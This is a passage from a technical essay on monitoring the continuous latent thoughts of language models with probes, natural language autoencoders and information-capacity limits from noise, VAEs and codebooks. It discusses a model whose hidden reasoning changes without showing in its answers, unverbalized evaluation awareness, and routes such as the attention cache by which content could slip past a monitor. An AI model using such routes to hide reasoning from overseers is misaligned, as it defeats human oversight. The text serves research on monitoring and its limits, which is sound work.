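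The version of Carmen's problem with 5 crosswords is a suitable twin because it changes the pairs total but none of the annotated results. A researcher could transplant the thought in which the probe reads 55 from the twin into the original problem. A model that follows the annotated path would still answer 70. A model that uses pairs would add the 25 minutes for the original problem's 5 leftover sudokus to the 55 and answer 80, which is wrong for both problems and hard to explain otherwise. An answer of 70 would be less informative, because the transplanted thought might also contain the twin's 15 minutes, or the model might recompute the pairs from the question.

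A narrower intervention would shift the thought only along the direction that the probe uses. It needs a comparison with equally large shifts in random directions, since any large enough disturbance can change an answer. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* made this comparison with 20 random directions and found no significant difference between them and the direction that supposedly encoded the kind of reasoning.

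### A detection study

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, used probes to look for reasoning that does not appear in a model's answers. The small Coconut-style model answered questions about social situations, such as whether to repay a loan from a friend. A marker in the prompt changed its reasoning but not its visible answer. A language model judge rated the answers moral in 91.7% of test cases with the marker and 94.2% without it.

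Ramjee trained a linear probe for each of the six thoughts to tell prompts with the marker from prompts without it. The training prompts came from a setting in which the marker changed the answer. The transfer test used the setting in which the answers were nearly the same, so a probe that only predicted the answer would fail. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Comparison | Thought 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
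|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair, different answers | 97.2 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| Transfer pair, similar answers (main text) | 89.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Transfer pair, similar answers (appendix) | 89.7 | 87.4 | 84.2 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

The last two rows seem to describe the same test, and Ramjee does not explain why they differ, but both show a fall. In the appendix, the fall comes almost entirely from missed cases. The probes detect 887 of 1,000 marked prompts at the first thought and 563 at the sixth, while false alarms stay below 100. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something harmful in its early thoughts and then suppressing it as it settles on an acceptable answer.

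The high accuracy at the first thought has a simpler possible explanation. The same marker distinguishes the prompts in both training and transfer, so the probe may have learned to detect the marker rather than the reasoning that followed. One of Ramjee's measurements is some evidence against this. A different marker, which had no effect on its own, barely changed the thoughts. Thoughts with and without it had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 (an angle of about 0.8 degrees), compared with 0.9952 (5.6 degrees) for the marker that changed the reasoning. But a linear probe can detect a very small shift if it is consistent, and Ramjee did not train one on the inert marker. A better test would be whether the probe still works when something other than the marker it was trained on causes the same reasoning.

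The fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the content may have disappeared by the sixth thought or may remain in a form the probe was not trained to read. Each thought had its own probe, so a change of format between thoughts would not by itself lower accuracy, but a difference between the training and transfer settings would. In training, the late thoughts probably contain more and more information about the coming answer, so the easiest way for a probe to separate the two groups is to read that answer. A probe that relies on the answer works poorly when the answers are alike.

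The cosine similarities suggest that some difference remains. At the sixth thought, the transfer pair still differs by about 2.4 degrees, three times the shift from the inert marker. Training a probe directly on that pair would show whether the difference is consistent. Content can also be rearranged over a series of thoughts without vanishing. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds that later thoughts in a graph-searching Coconut model mostly reorganise earlier candidates and less often add new ones.

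Ramjee did not try a text decoder, so the study cannot show that the probes found anything that decoded text would not have contained. Ramjee also did not intervene on the thoughts. The model can attend to the marker in the prompt when it writes its answer, so without a transplant we cannot tell how much the thoughts contribute. The result is still useful for monitoring. The 2.5-point difference in the judged answers is far too small to explain an accuracy of 89%, so the first thought contains information about the prompt's condition that is mostly not apparent in the answer.

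### What the minimality audit measures

*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, June 2026) appears to address surplus content more directly. This audit tests six latent reasoning methods for four properties, including minimality, which requires a thought to keep what the output needs and discard the rest of the input. In the paper's example, someone mentions that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and then asks whether 13 is prime. A minimal thought would drop the remark about *Hamlet*.

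They estimate this with two scores. In both, the reader is the reasoning model itself, which receives the thought as part of a prompt. Let *Q* be the question, *O* the model's output and *Z* the thought, and let CE be the model's average surprise at a text, given what stands after the bar:

output information = [CE(*O*) − CE(*O* | *Z*)] / [CE(*O*) − CE(*O* | *O*)]

extra input information = [CE(*Q* | *O*) − CE(*Q* | *O*, *Z*)] / [CE(*Q* | *O*) − CE(*Q* | *O*, *Q*)]

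The first score measures how much the thought helps the model produce the output, as a share of the help it gets from seeing the output itself. The second measures how much the thought helps the model restate the question when it already has the output. A perfectly minimal thought would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

All six methods failed the audit, but not because their thoughts held too much. For CODI and SIM-CoT, the output information was 4% to 33%, and the extra input information was exactly zero. For CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, a random vector scored almost as well on output information (3.5%) as the actual thoughts (4.3%). Seddik and Fard conclude that the model recovers little of either kind of information when they prompt it this way. The zeros may not be measurements, because the audit sets the extra input score to zero for any model whose surprisal on the question falls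 by less than 10% when it can see the question. Random vectors also scored exactly zero.

Minimality also does not measure surplus content, because its baseline is the output rather than the decoded text, and the extra information it counts is about the question, which a monitor already has. A thought could therefore pass the test while containing the 45 minutes, or fail it merely for copying the *Hamlet* remark. To measure surplus, the audit would have to include the question and the decoded text in both prompts and score the model on the steps of another path.

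Stability, another property in the audit, is more relevant to the question of several paths. Seddik and Fard sampled eight outputs per question and grouped them by similarity. They then tested whether a single direction in the thoughts could identify the questions whose outputs fell into more than one group. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random question with several groups ranks above a random question with one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI scored 0.79 and SIM-CoT 0.81, while an embedding of the question scored 0.56 to 0.57.

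Training with an auxiliary decoder therefore did not remove this signal. But the signal shows only whether the outputs vary, not which solutions the thought contains. A model may produce several different wrong answers to a question that is difficult for it, and its thoughts could reflect that uncertainty without containing any alternative solution.

### A reader that answers questions

Probes need a separate label for each kind of content. A more flexible reader would take a thought and an open question, such as "What is the model thinking about?", and answer in words. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an exploratory attempt to build such a reader for Coconut-style thoughts. iter.ca calls the notes quick and unpolished, and they include no accuracy figures.

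The thoughts came from a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. The reader was trained on three tasks: predicting how removing a step would affect the answer, predicting the final answer early, and reconstructing the prompt from the thoughts and the answer. Its replies were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the reader answered "72", the final answer to the problem. The author's explanation is that every training task involved the final answer, so the reader learned to find little else.

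This is the same limitation a decoder has, but with different training targets. The author points out that training would require correct descriptions of thoughts, and that producing them would require having already solved the problem of interpreting thoughts. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by training without such descriptions.

*Cocoracle*, a related project by syvb, fine-tuned a Coconut-trained GPT-2 large to answer questions about its own hidden states while adding long numbers. It was trained to report the annotated step, for example "4+4=8 write 8". The fine-tuned model reproduced 6.9% of steps exactly. Linear probes on a smaller model identified the first token of the step every time and the full answer 42% of the time. Without a probe that sees only the question, it is unclear how much of this came from the thoughts. The score, like a decoder's loss, also does not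 measure whether the thoughts carry a second path.

### What a failed search rules out

A positive result that holds under the controls shows that the vectors carry one kind of content, but a negative result rules out that content only for the label, class of readers and data tested.

If a probe finds no trace of the 45, the thought could still hold the 25 minutes for the leftover sudokus or a method that nobody has thought of. A linear probe would also miss a yes-or-no fact that the model encodes by whether two coordinates have the same sign, although a small network could read it easily. The same limits apply to the description in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* of Coconut's thoughts as placeholders that encode little directly interpretable information.

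Whether a probe appears to work can depend on the data used to test it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses probes to look for signs that a model that reasons in text recognises it is being tested without writing so. One direction, computed from contrasting examples, had an AUC of 0.931 on difficult reasoning tasks but scored below chance on ordinary chats. The best of the trained probes had a median of only 0.661 across four benchmarks.

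Small samples also limit what a probe can detect. With 1,000 test questions and a label that guessing gets right half the time, chance alone can move a probe's accuracy by about 3 percentage points in either direction. A score of 50% therefore doesn't rule out content that would raise accuracy to 52%, or content that appears in only a few of the questions.

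## Ways to bound what the text leaves out

Probes can find particular content in a thought, but however many probes fail, they don't bound what else it contains. Researchers can set a bound by rebuilding the vector from text, so that anything the text omits shows up as reconstruction error, or by restricting the vector so that it has little room for unreported content.

### Rebuilding the vector from text

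An auxiliary decoder learns to write the annotated step. A natural language autoencoder learns to write text from which a second network can rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes a hidden state from one layer, in the place of a word's embedding, and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and outputs a vector. If *h* is the original vector and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, training minimises

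loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients cannot pass through sampled text, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

Without fine-tuning, copies of the model write nonsense when given a hidden state as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by fine-tuning both networks on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each hidden state, and they penalise the verbalizer for moving far from that style. The fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and, for three Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

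This loss penalises omissions, unlike the loss of an auxiliary decoder. If the first thought in Carmen's problem contains the 30 and the 40 but the description mentions only the 30, the rebuilt vector will tend to lack the 40 and lie farther from the original.

Published tests have used the hidden states of models that read and write ordinary text, and nobody appears to have tried the method on continuous thoughts. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that existing autoencoders work without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model.

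Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied released verbalizers to models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never say it. On identical text that did not contain the word, the descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizers therefore recovered information from the vectors that was not in the text. Coconut and CODI change a model more deeply than this fine-tuning does, because they train it to process a new kind of input, so an autoencoder for them would probably need training on their continuous thoughts.

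### Why unexplained variance does not measure content

A description that explains 75% of the variance in the vectors can still leave out more than a quarter of their content. Variance measures how widely the numbers spread, and a small difference in them can carry an important fact.

Suppose a thought vector has 768 independent directions that all vary equally, and one of them is a yes-or-no flag for whether the model is following a second path. The flag accounts for 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%, so a reconstruction that misses only the flag still scores 0.9987. At a score of 0.75, the missing variance equals that of 192 such directions, which could hold 192 flags or only noise.

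Real vectors spread their variance less evenly than this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, they explain 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance lies along a single direction, and they miss 33% of the variance in all other directions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a direction with high variance can have little effect on behaviour, while one with lower variance has more.

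Converting the score into bits doesn't give a useful limit either. Explaining 75% of the variance halves the typical error in each number. If the numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, this saves one bit per number, or 768 of the 12,288 bits in the raw count, which leaves up to 11,520. Most of those are probably meaningless digits, but we can't confirm that from the reconstruction.

The score can also understate what a description conveys. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of a vector that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is one bit of information. But left and right average to zero, as all four do, so the best reconstruction by squared distance is still zero, and it is no closer to the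 vector than before. Training on squared distance therefore doesn't reward the verbalizer for including such information.

### Text that identifies a vector without describing it

A high score also doesn't show that the text states what the thought contains, a problem that is especially serious for continuous thoughts. The question and the model's weights determine each thought, so a verbalizer could just restate Carmen's question. A powerful enough reconstructor could then work through the problem and rebuild the thought exactly, giving a score of 1 even though the text never mentioned 30, 40 or 45. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion and find only partial signs of it, such as quoted sentences. They point out that descriptions of under 500 tokens cannot reproduce the longer texts they train on. A grade-school maths problem, however, fits easily within that limit.

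Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows a text has enough information to pick out a vector, but the text may still describe that vector wrongly. They think an explanation should be checked independently, for example by changing a state and seeing whether the model behaves as predicted.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference on a released autoencoder. It treated the verbalizer's description as the true account of a vector and used the reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a human monitor. The true account beat descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent rivals that changed one claim to a false one, it won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), which is not clearly better than guessing. A monitor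 looking for a second path in Carmen's problem would need to make this kind of distinction, for example between 45 and 55.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests descriptions of hidden states by changing individual claims and rebuilding the vector each time. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a specific claim with a false one made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested, though this is a lower limit because the test is not very sensitive. Probes also recovered specific facts from these hidden states only about a third as accurately as the general topic, so the hidden states probably didn't contain many of the details.

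Dingeto then trained small autoencoders on artificial data whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the two networks developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. An independently trained reconstructor made little use of them. Tests of released autoencoders found less sign of such codes. In Denamganaï's experiment, having another model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning caused a loss of only 2.1% of the distance to another vector's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found only small losses when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French.

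Even without a private code, text can encode a vector while almost everything it states is false. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, using plausible summaries in the first stage of training for one and deliberately implausible summaries for the other. The first autoencoder ended up explaining 70% of the variance and the second 68%. A language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the second one's. The second may have done nearly as well at rebuilding the vector because even the implausible summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which helps a great deal.

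Further training does not reliably fix this. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported by the source text. Lek and colleagues' own version, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible vectors, so "horizontal" would earn credit in the example above. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the share of unsupported claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, and its descriptions were about as useful for predicting facts about the text and the model.

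In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made descriptions more accurate by adding a reward for true claims near the end of training. One of their tests comes close to looking for an unreported solution method. Qwen3-8B answered maths problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the description of its state just before the answer named a plausible technique for the problem. Scores rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions may drop information useful to an auditor if other information does more to reconstruct the vector.

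*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that recovers the source text from a hidden state and has a separate model answer questions about it. This improved recovery of details by up to 9.3 percentage points. For a continuous thought, however, the source text is mostly the question, which the monitor already has.

### Putting the reconstruction in the vector's place

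A stronger test replaces the original vector with the rebuilt one and lets the model continue. If the answers stay the same, the text preserved what the model needed. The research group EleutherAI described a similar plan for sparse autoencoders. A language model would simulate the dictionary entries from written descriptions, and researchers would patch the result back into the network. One obstacle was that sparse autoencoders rebuild the vectors imperfectly even without the descriptions.

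The closest existing result comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then rebuilt a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's state changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the state with the vector rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus's behaviour. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder read the layer where earlier work had located the plan. These experiments tested whether an edited description can redirect a model, not whether an unedited one preserves everything that matters.

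For continuous thoughts, the test could run as follows:

1. Run the model on a question and save its six thoughts and its answer.
2. Turn each thought into text, using an auxiliary decoder or a verbalizer, and have an unrelated model paraphrase the text to break any private code.
3. Rebuild each vector from its paraphrase alone, without access to the question, and restore its original length, which these autoencoders discard.
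4. Put all six rebuilt vectors in place of the originals and compare the new answer with the old one, including cases where the old answer was wrong.

The test should replace all six thoughts at once, because information missing from one may survive in another. It also needs two controls. The first uses vectors rebuilt from a different problem's text. If these don't change the answer, the thoughts have no influence on it and any text would pass the test, as would probably happen with Coconut on ProsQA. The second uses random errors as large as the reconstruction errors, to show how much damage imprecision alone causes.

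If none of 1,000 answers changes, the true rate of change on similar questions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bounds the effect of what the text leaves out, but not its amount. A thought could still contain the 40 without the text mentioning it, if later runs can recompute it. The test could also miss content that matters only in rare situations, which may be the most important ones to monitor. Comparing the probabilities of all possible answers would be more sensitive than comparing only the answers given.

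### Adding noise to the vector

A limit on the vector itself works even if nobody can read the vector. Suppose that each number in a thought has variance *P*, and that the system adds random noise with variance *N* before the next run reads it. The noisy numbers vary over a range proportional to √(*P* + *N*), and the noise blurs together values that are closer than about √*N*. The next run can therefore tell apart roughly √(1 + *P*/*N*) values. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel makes this exact. For a vector of *d* numbers, the capacity in bits is

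*C* = (*d*/2) × log₂(1 + *P*/*N*).

The numbers can convey at most this much on average, however they are arranged, and they convey less when they vary together. The table applies the formula to a vector of 768 numbers.

| Signal-to-noise ratio, *P*/*N* | Bits per number | Bits per vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.73 | 1,328 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 384 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 101 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 27 |

A signal-to-noise ratio of 1 lowers the limit per thought vector from 12,288 bits to 384. Pythia-160M could recover about that much from a single optimised vector of the same width, so the lower limit might not restrict a small model much. At a ratio of 0.2, six thought vectors can carry at most 606 bits in total.

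The system has to fix the strength of the signal before it adds noise, or the model could learn to produce numbers large enough to make the noise negligible. The noise must also be fresh at every step and present whenever the model is in use, because noise added only during training doesn't limit how much information the vectors can carry afterward.

Even heavy noise leaves room for a few important facts. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, any single number in the vector is nearly unreadable, but a model can spread one fact across all 768 numbers. If ten yes-or-no flags share the signal equally, each in its own direction, each flag stands out from the noise by a factor of √(768 × 0.2/10), or 3.9. The model would misread a given flag on its next run less than once in 10,000 times. With 50 flags, the factor falls to 1.8 and the error rate rises to about 4%.

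### Limits from a variational autoencoder or a codebook

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) learns how much noise to apply to each number. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number, and the system draws the value at random from the bell curve they define. Training penalises the encoder when this curve differs from a fixed reference curve, the *prior*, which usually has mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of mismatch that appears in a decoder's loss.

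The average penalty is also an upper limit on information. Let *q*(*z* | *x*) be the distribution of the vector for input *x*, *q*(*z*) its distribution over all inputs, and *p*(*z*) the prior. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*z*) inside the logarithm splits the penalty in two:

average of log₂[*q*(*z* | *x*)/*p*(*z*)] = average of log₂[*q*(*z* | *x*)/*q*(*z*)] + average of log₂[*q*(*z*)/*p*(*z*)].

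The first term on the right is *I*(*X*; *Z*), the information that the vector carries about its input. The second is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The average penalty is therefore an upper bound on *I*(*X*; *Z*). Most software reports the penalty in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

For one number, the penalty in nats is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If σ² is 0.5 and μ² averages 0.5, the average penalty is 0.347 nats, or half a bit. Over 768 numbers, the total is 384 bits, the same as the noise formula gives for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

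The limit holds only if the model samples a random value at inference. Many systems pass on the mean μ instead, which removes the noise and therefore the limit. The limit is also an average over inputs, so one input in 1,000 could use 10,000 bits and add only 10 bits to the average.

A *codebook* gives a limit that doesn't depend on averages. If the system replaces every thought with the nearest of *K* stored vectors, the next run can receive only *K* different messages, or log₂ *K* bits. A codebook of 65,536 entries allows 16 bits per thought, and one of 64 entries allows 6, just enough for someone who has the question to pick out one of the 48 possible first steps in Carmen's problem. The entries have no labels, so a codebook limits how much information a thought contains without revealing what that information is. Rounding the numbers in the vector is a much weaker restriction, since even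 one bit per number leaves 768 bits.

Feeding back a mixture of word embeddings, as Soft Thinking and Latent-SFT do, doesn't impose a similar restriction. Every embedding in the mixture belongs to a known word, but the weights can take any value between 0 and 1. If the next run could distinguish 1,000 weights, a mixture of only "30" and "40" would carry about 10 bits beyond the choice of the two words. With tens of thousands of words to mix, the possible vectors generally fill a region of the full space. Rounding the mixture would create a limit. For example, if each thought could mix only four of GPT-2's tokens, with 16 possible weights for each, it could carry at most about 74 bits.

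### What the limits cost in accuracy

Latent reasoning methods already use all these devices, but generally for other reasons. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes a discrete method and describes ReGuLaR as setting latent reasoning within a VAE. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses a VAE encoder to turn written solutions into continuous thoughts for training. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces written reasoning with abstract tokens from a finite set, and suggests that this can match the efficiency of latent reasoning without continuous vectors.

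The most detailed evidence on accuracy comes from FLaRe, which refines a block of eight thoughts from random noise. These thoughts are modeled on vectors that a VAE produced from written solutions. Ouali and colleagues trained VAEs of several sizes and measured how well the resulting models solved GSM8k problems.

| Size of the block | Solutions the VAE reproduced exactly (%) | Model accuracy (%) |
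|---|---|---|
| 8 vectors of 256 numbers | 93.7 | 42.7 |
| 8 vectors of 512 numbers | 96.8 | 47.1 |
| 8 vectors of 768 numbers | 96.4 | 44.4 |
| 16 vectors of 512 numbers | 98.6 | 39.7 |
| 32 vectors of 512 numbers | 99.4 | 25.4 |

Halving the width from 512 to 256 lowered the score by 4.4 points, but larger blocks also lowered it, the largest by more than 20 points. Ouali and colleagues explain that the model has to generate every detail the block preserves, so extra precision makes its task harder.

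FLaRe also mixed noise into half of the blocks while training its VAE, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.96 if each number has a variance of 1. Leaving this noise out lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 44.5%. If the noise were always present, the formula would limit a block of eight vectors of 512 numbers to about 1,990 bits. But the noise is absent when the model answers questions, and the training targets for the thoughts are the VAE's means. The KL penalty also has a weight of only 0.00001, because raising it damaged reconstruction before it helped. FLaRe's training therefore doesn't limit how much information the thoughts can carry when the model answers questions, though the results suggest that a model can tolerate a good deal of noise.

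Two other comparisons suggest that a tight limit need not reduce accuracy much. Written reasoning is itself a codebook method, with at most 15.6 bits per token for GPT-2, and it beats Coconut on GSM8k, although it takes more steps. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model whose thought positions contain the same learned vectors for every question. Those vectors carry zero bits about the problem, yet the control scored less than 10 points below Coconut on GSM8k and less than 3 points below it on ProsQA. No published study appears to have kept the noise on during use, calculated the limit and measured accuracy at several values of it. That experiment would take fairly little compute with models of this size.

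### Subtracting the annotated step

A limit on the whole vector becomes more informative when part of the capacity is accounted for. Let *X* stand for the problem, its annotated step and everything the model has computed before the system adds noise. Let *S* be the annotated step alone and *Z* the noisy vector. Since *S* is part of *X*, the information in the vector splits into a part about the step and a part about everything else:

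*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *I*(*S*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *S*).

The noise keeps the left side at or below *C*. A decoder's loss shows that the first term on the right is at least *R*, where *R* is the step's entropy minus the loss. Therefore

*I*(*X*; *Z* | *S*) ≤ *C* − *R*.

If the vector carries at most 100 bits and at least 60 of them (*R*) concern the annotated step, at most 40 bits can concern anything else. This subtraction is valid only if the decoder receives the same noisy vector as the next run. Overestimating the step's entropy would make *R* too large and the remainder too small.

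An arithmetic step that combines two numbers below 1,000 with one of four operations contains at most about 22 bits, because the numbers and the operation determine the result. *R* therefore could not be near 60 for such steps. With *C* at 100, at least 78 bits would remain unaccounted for even if the decoder were perfect. An *R* of 60 would require longer steps, such as sentences of prose.

A remainder of 40 bits is also a loose limit. Someone who has Carmen's question needs less than 6 bits to identify a first step, so 40 bits could specify six more steps. The subtraction can rule out a second path only if *C* exceeds *R* by no more than a few bits, and a single flag only if the difference is less than one bit. It is more useful for ruling out long hidden content, such as a detailed plan in words.

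This limit applies to information in Shannon's sense, whereas surplus content depends on what particular readers can use. The limit still holds for readers with enough computing power. Without the real vector, they could draw many vectors that go with the same step, make a prediction from each and average the results. On average, they would lose at most *C* − *R* bits compared with having the real vector, at least for facts settled before the noise is added. For a 40-bit limit, however, they might need about a trillion draws. Readers with less computing power can gain more than 40 bits of usable information from a 40-bit message, as when a short key decrypts a long document.

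### The route around the vector

All these limits apply to the vector that a model feeds back to its first layer, but later runs also receive information through a cache. At each position, every layer of a transformer computes and stores a *key* and a *value*, two vectors that later positions use when they attend to that position. In Aswal and colleagues' equations for Coconut and CODI, each new hidden state and the answer depend on the question and all the thoughts so far. *CoLT* (2026), which describes a latent reasoning method for models that also process images, likewise notes that later thoughts and the answer can attend to all earlier thoughts.

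GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so each position adds 12 keys and 12 values to the cache, each with 768 numbers, for a total of 18,432. The noise or codebook applies only to the 768 numbers fed back into the first layer. Suppose that, while the model processes the second thought in Carmen's problem, a middle layer attends to the 5 and the 8 in the question and computes 40. The value it stores can contain the 40, and the next run can read it from there, even if the limited vector can hold only the 30. In the control model with fixed vectors, everything the model computes about a problem reaches the answer through the cache, so this control shows how much a model can do this way.

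The limit is still useful despite the cache, because cached information never moves back down the layers. A result computed in layer 8 is available to later positions only from layer 9 onwards, so a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers must send an intermediate result through the limited vector. But a second path through a grade-school problem is short, and one such as adding 10 and 5 and then multiplying by 3 to get 45 may well fit within a single pass through the network.

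The limit could be extended to the cache, but even with heavy noise on every key and value (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2), each position could still pass on about 2,400 bits. Reading more of the network's state does not ensure that the text is complete either. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer hidden states from 28 layers, plus a summary of earlier positions, but their reconstructor had to rebuild only one layer at one position. They point out that the verbalizer may leave out information from other layers and positions that does not help with that reconstruction.

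A strict limit would have to stop later runs from attending to the cached states of earlier thoughts. It would also have to block access to the question's cached states, because the model can store results there that it computed while reading the question, as fine-tuned models seem to do on ProsQA. The thoughts would then have to carry every number from the question that the model still needed, which would require a larger *C* and leave more room for unreported content.
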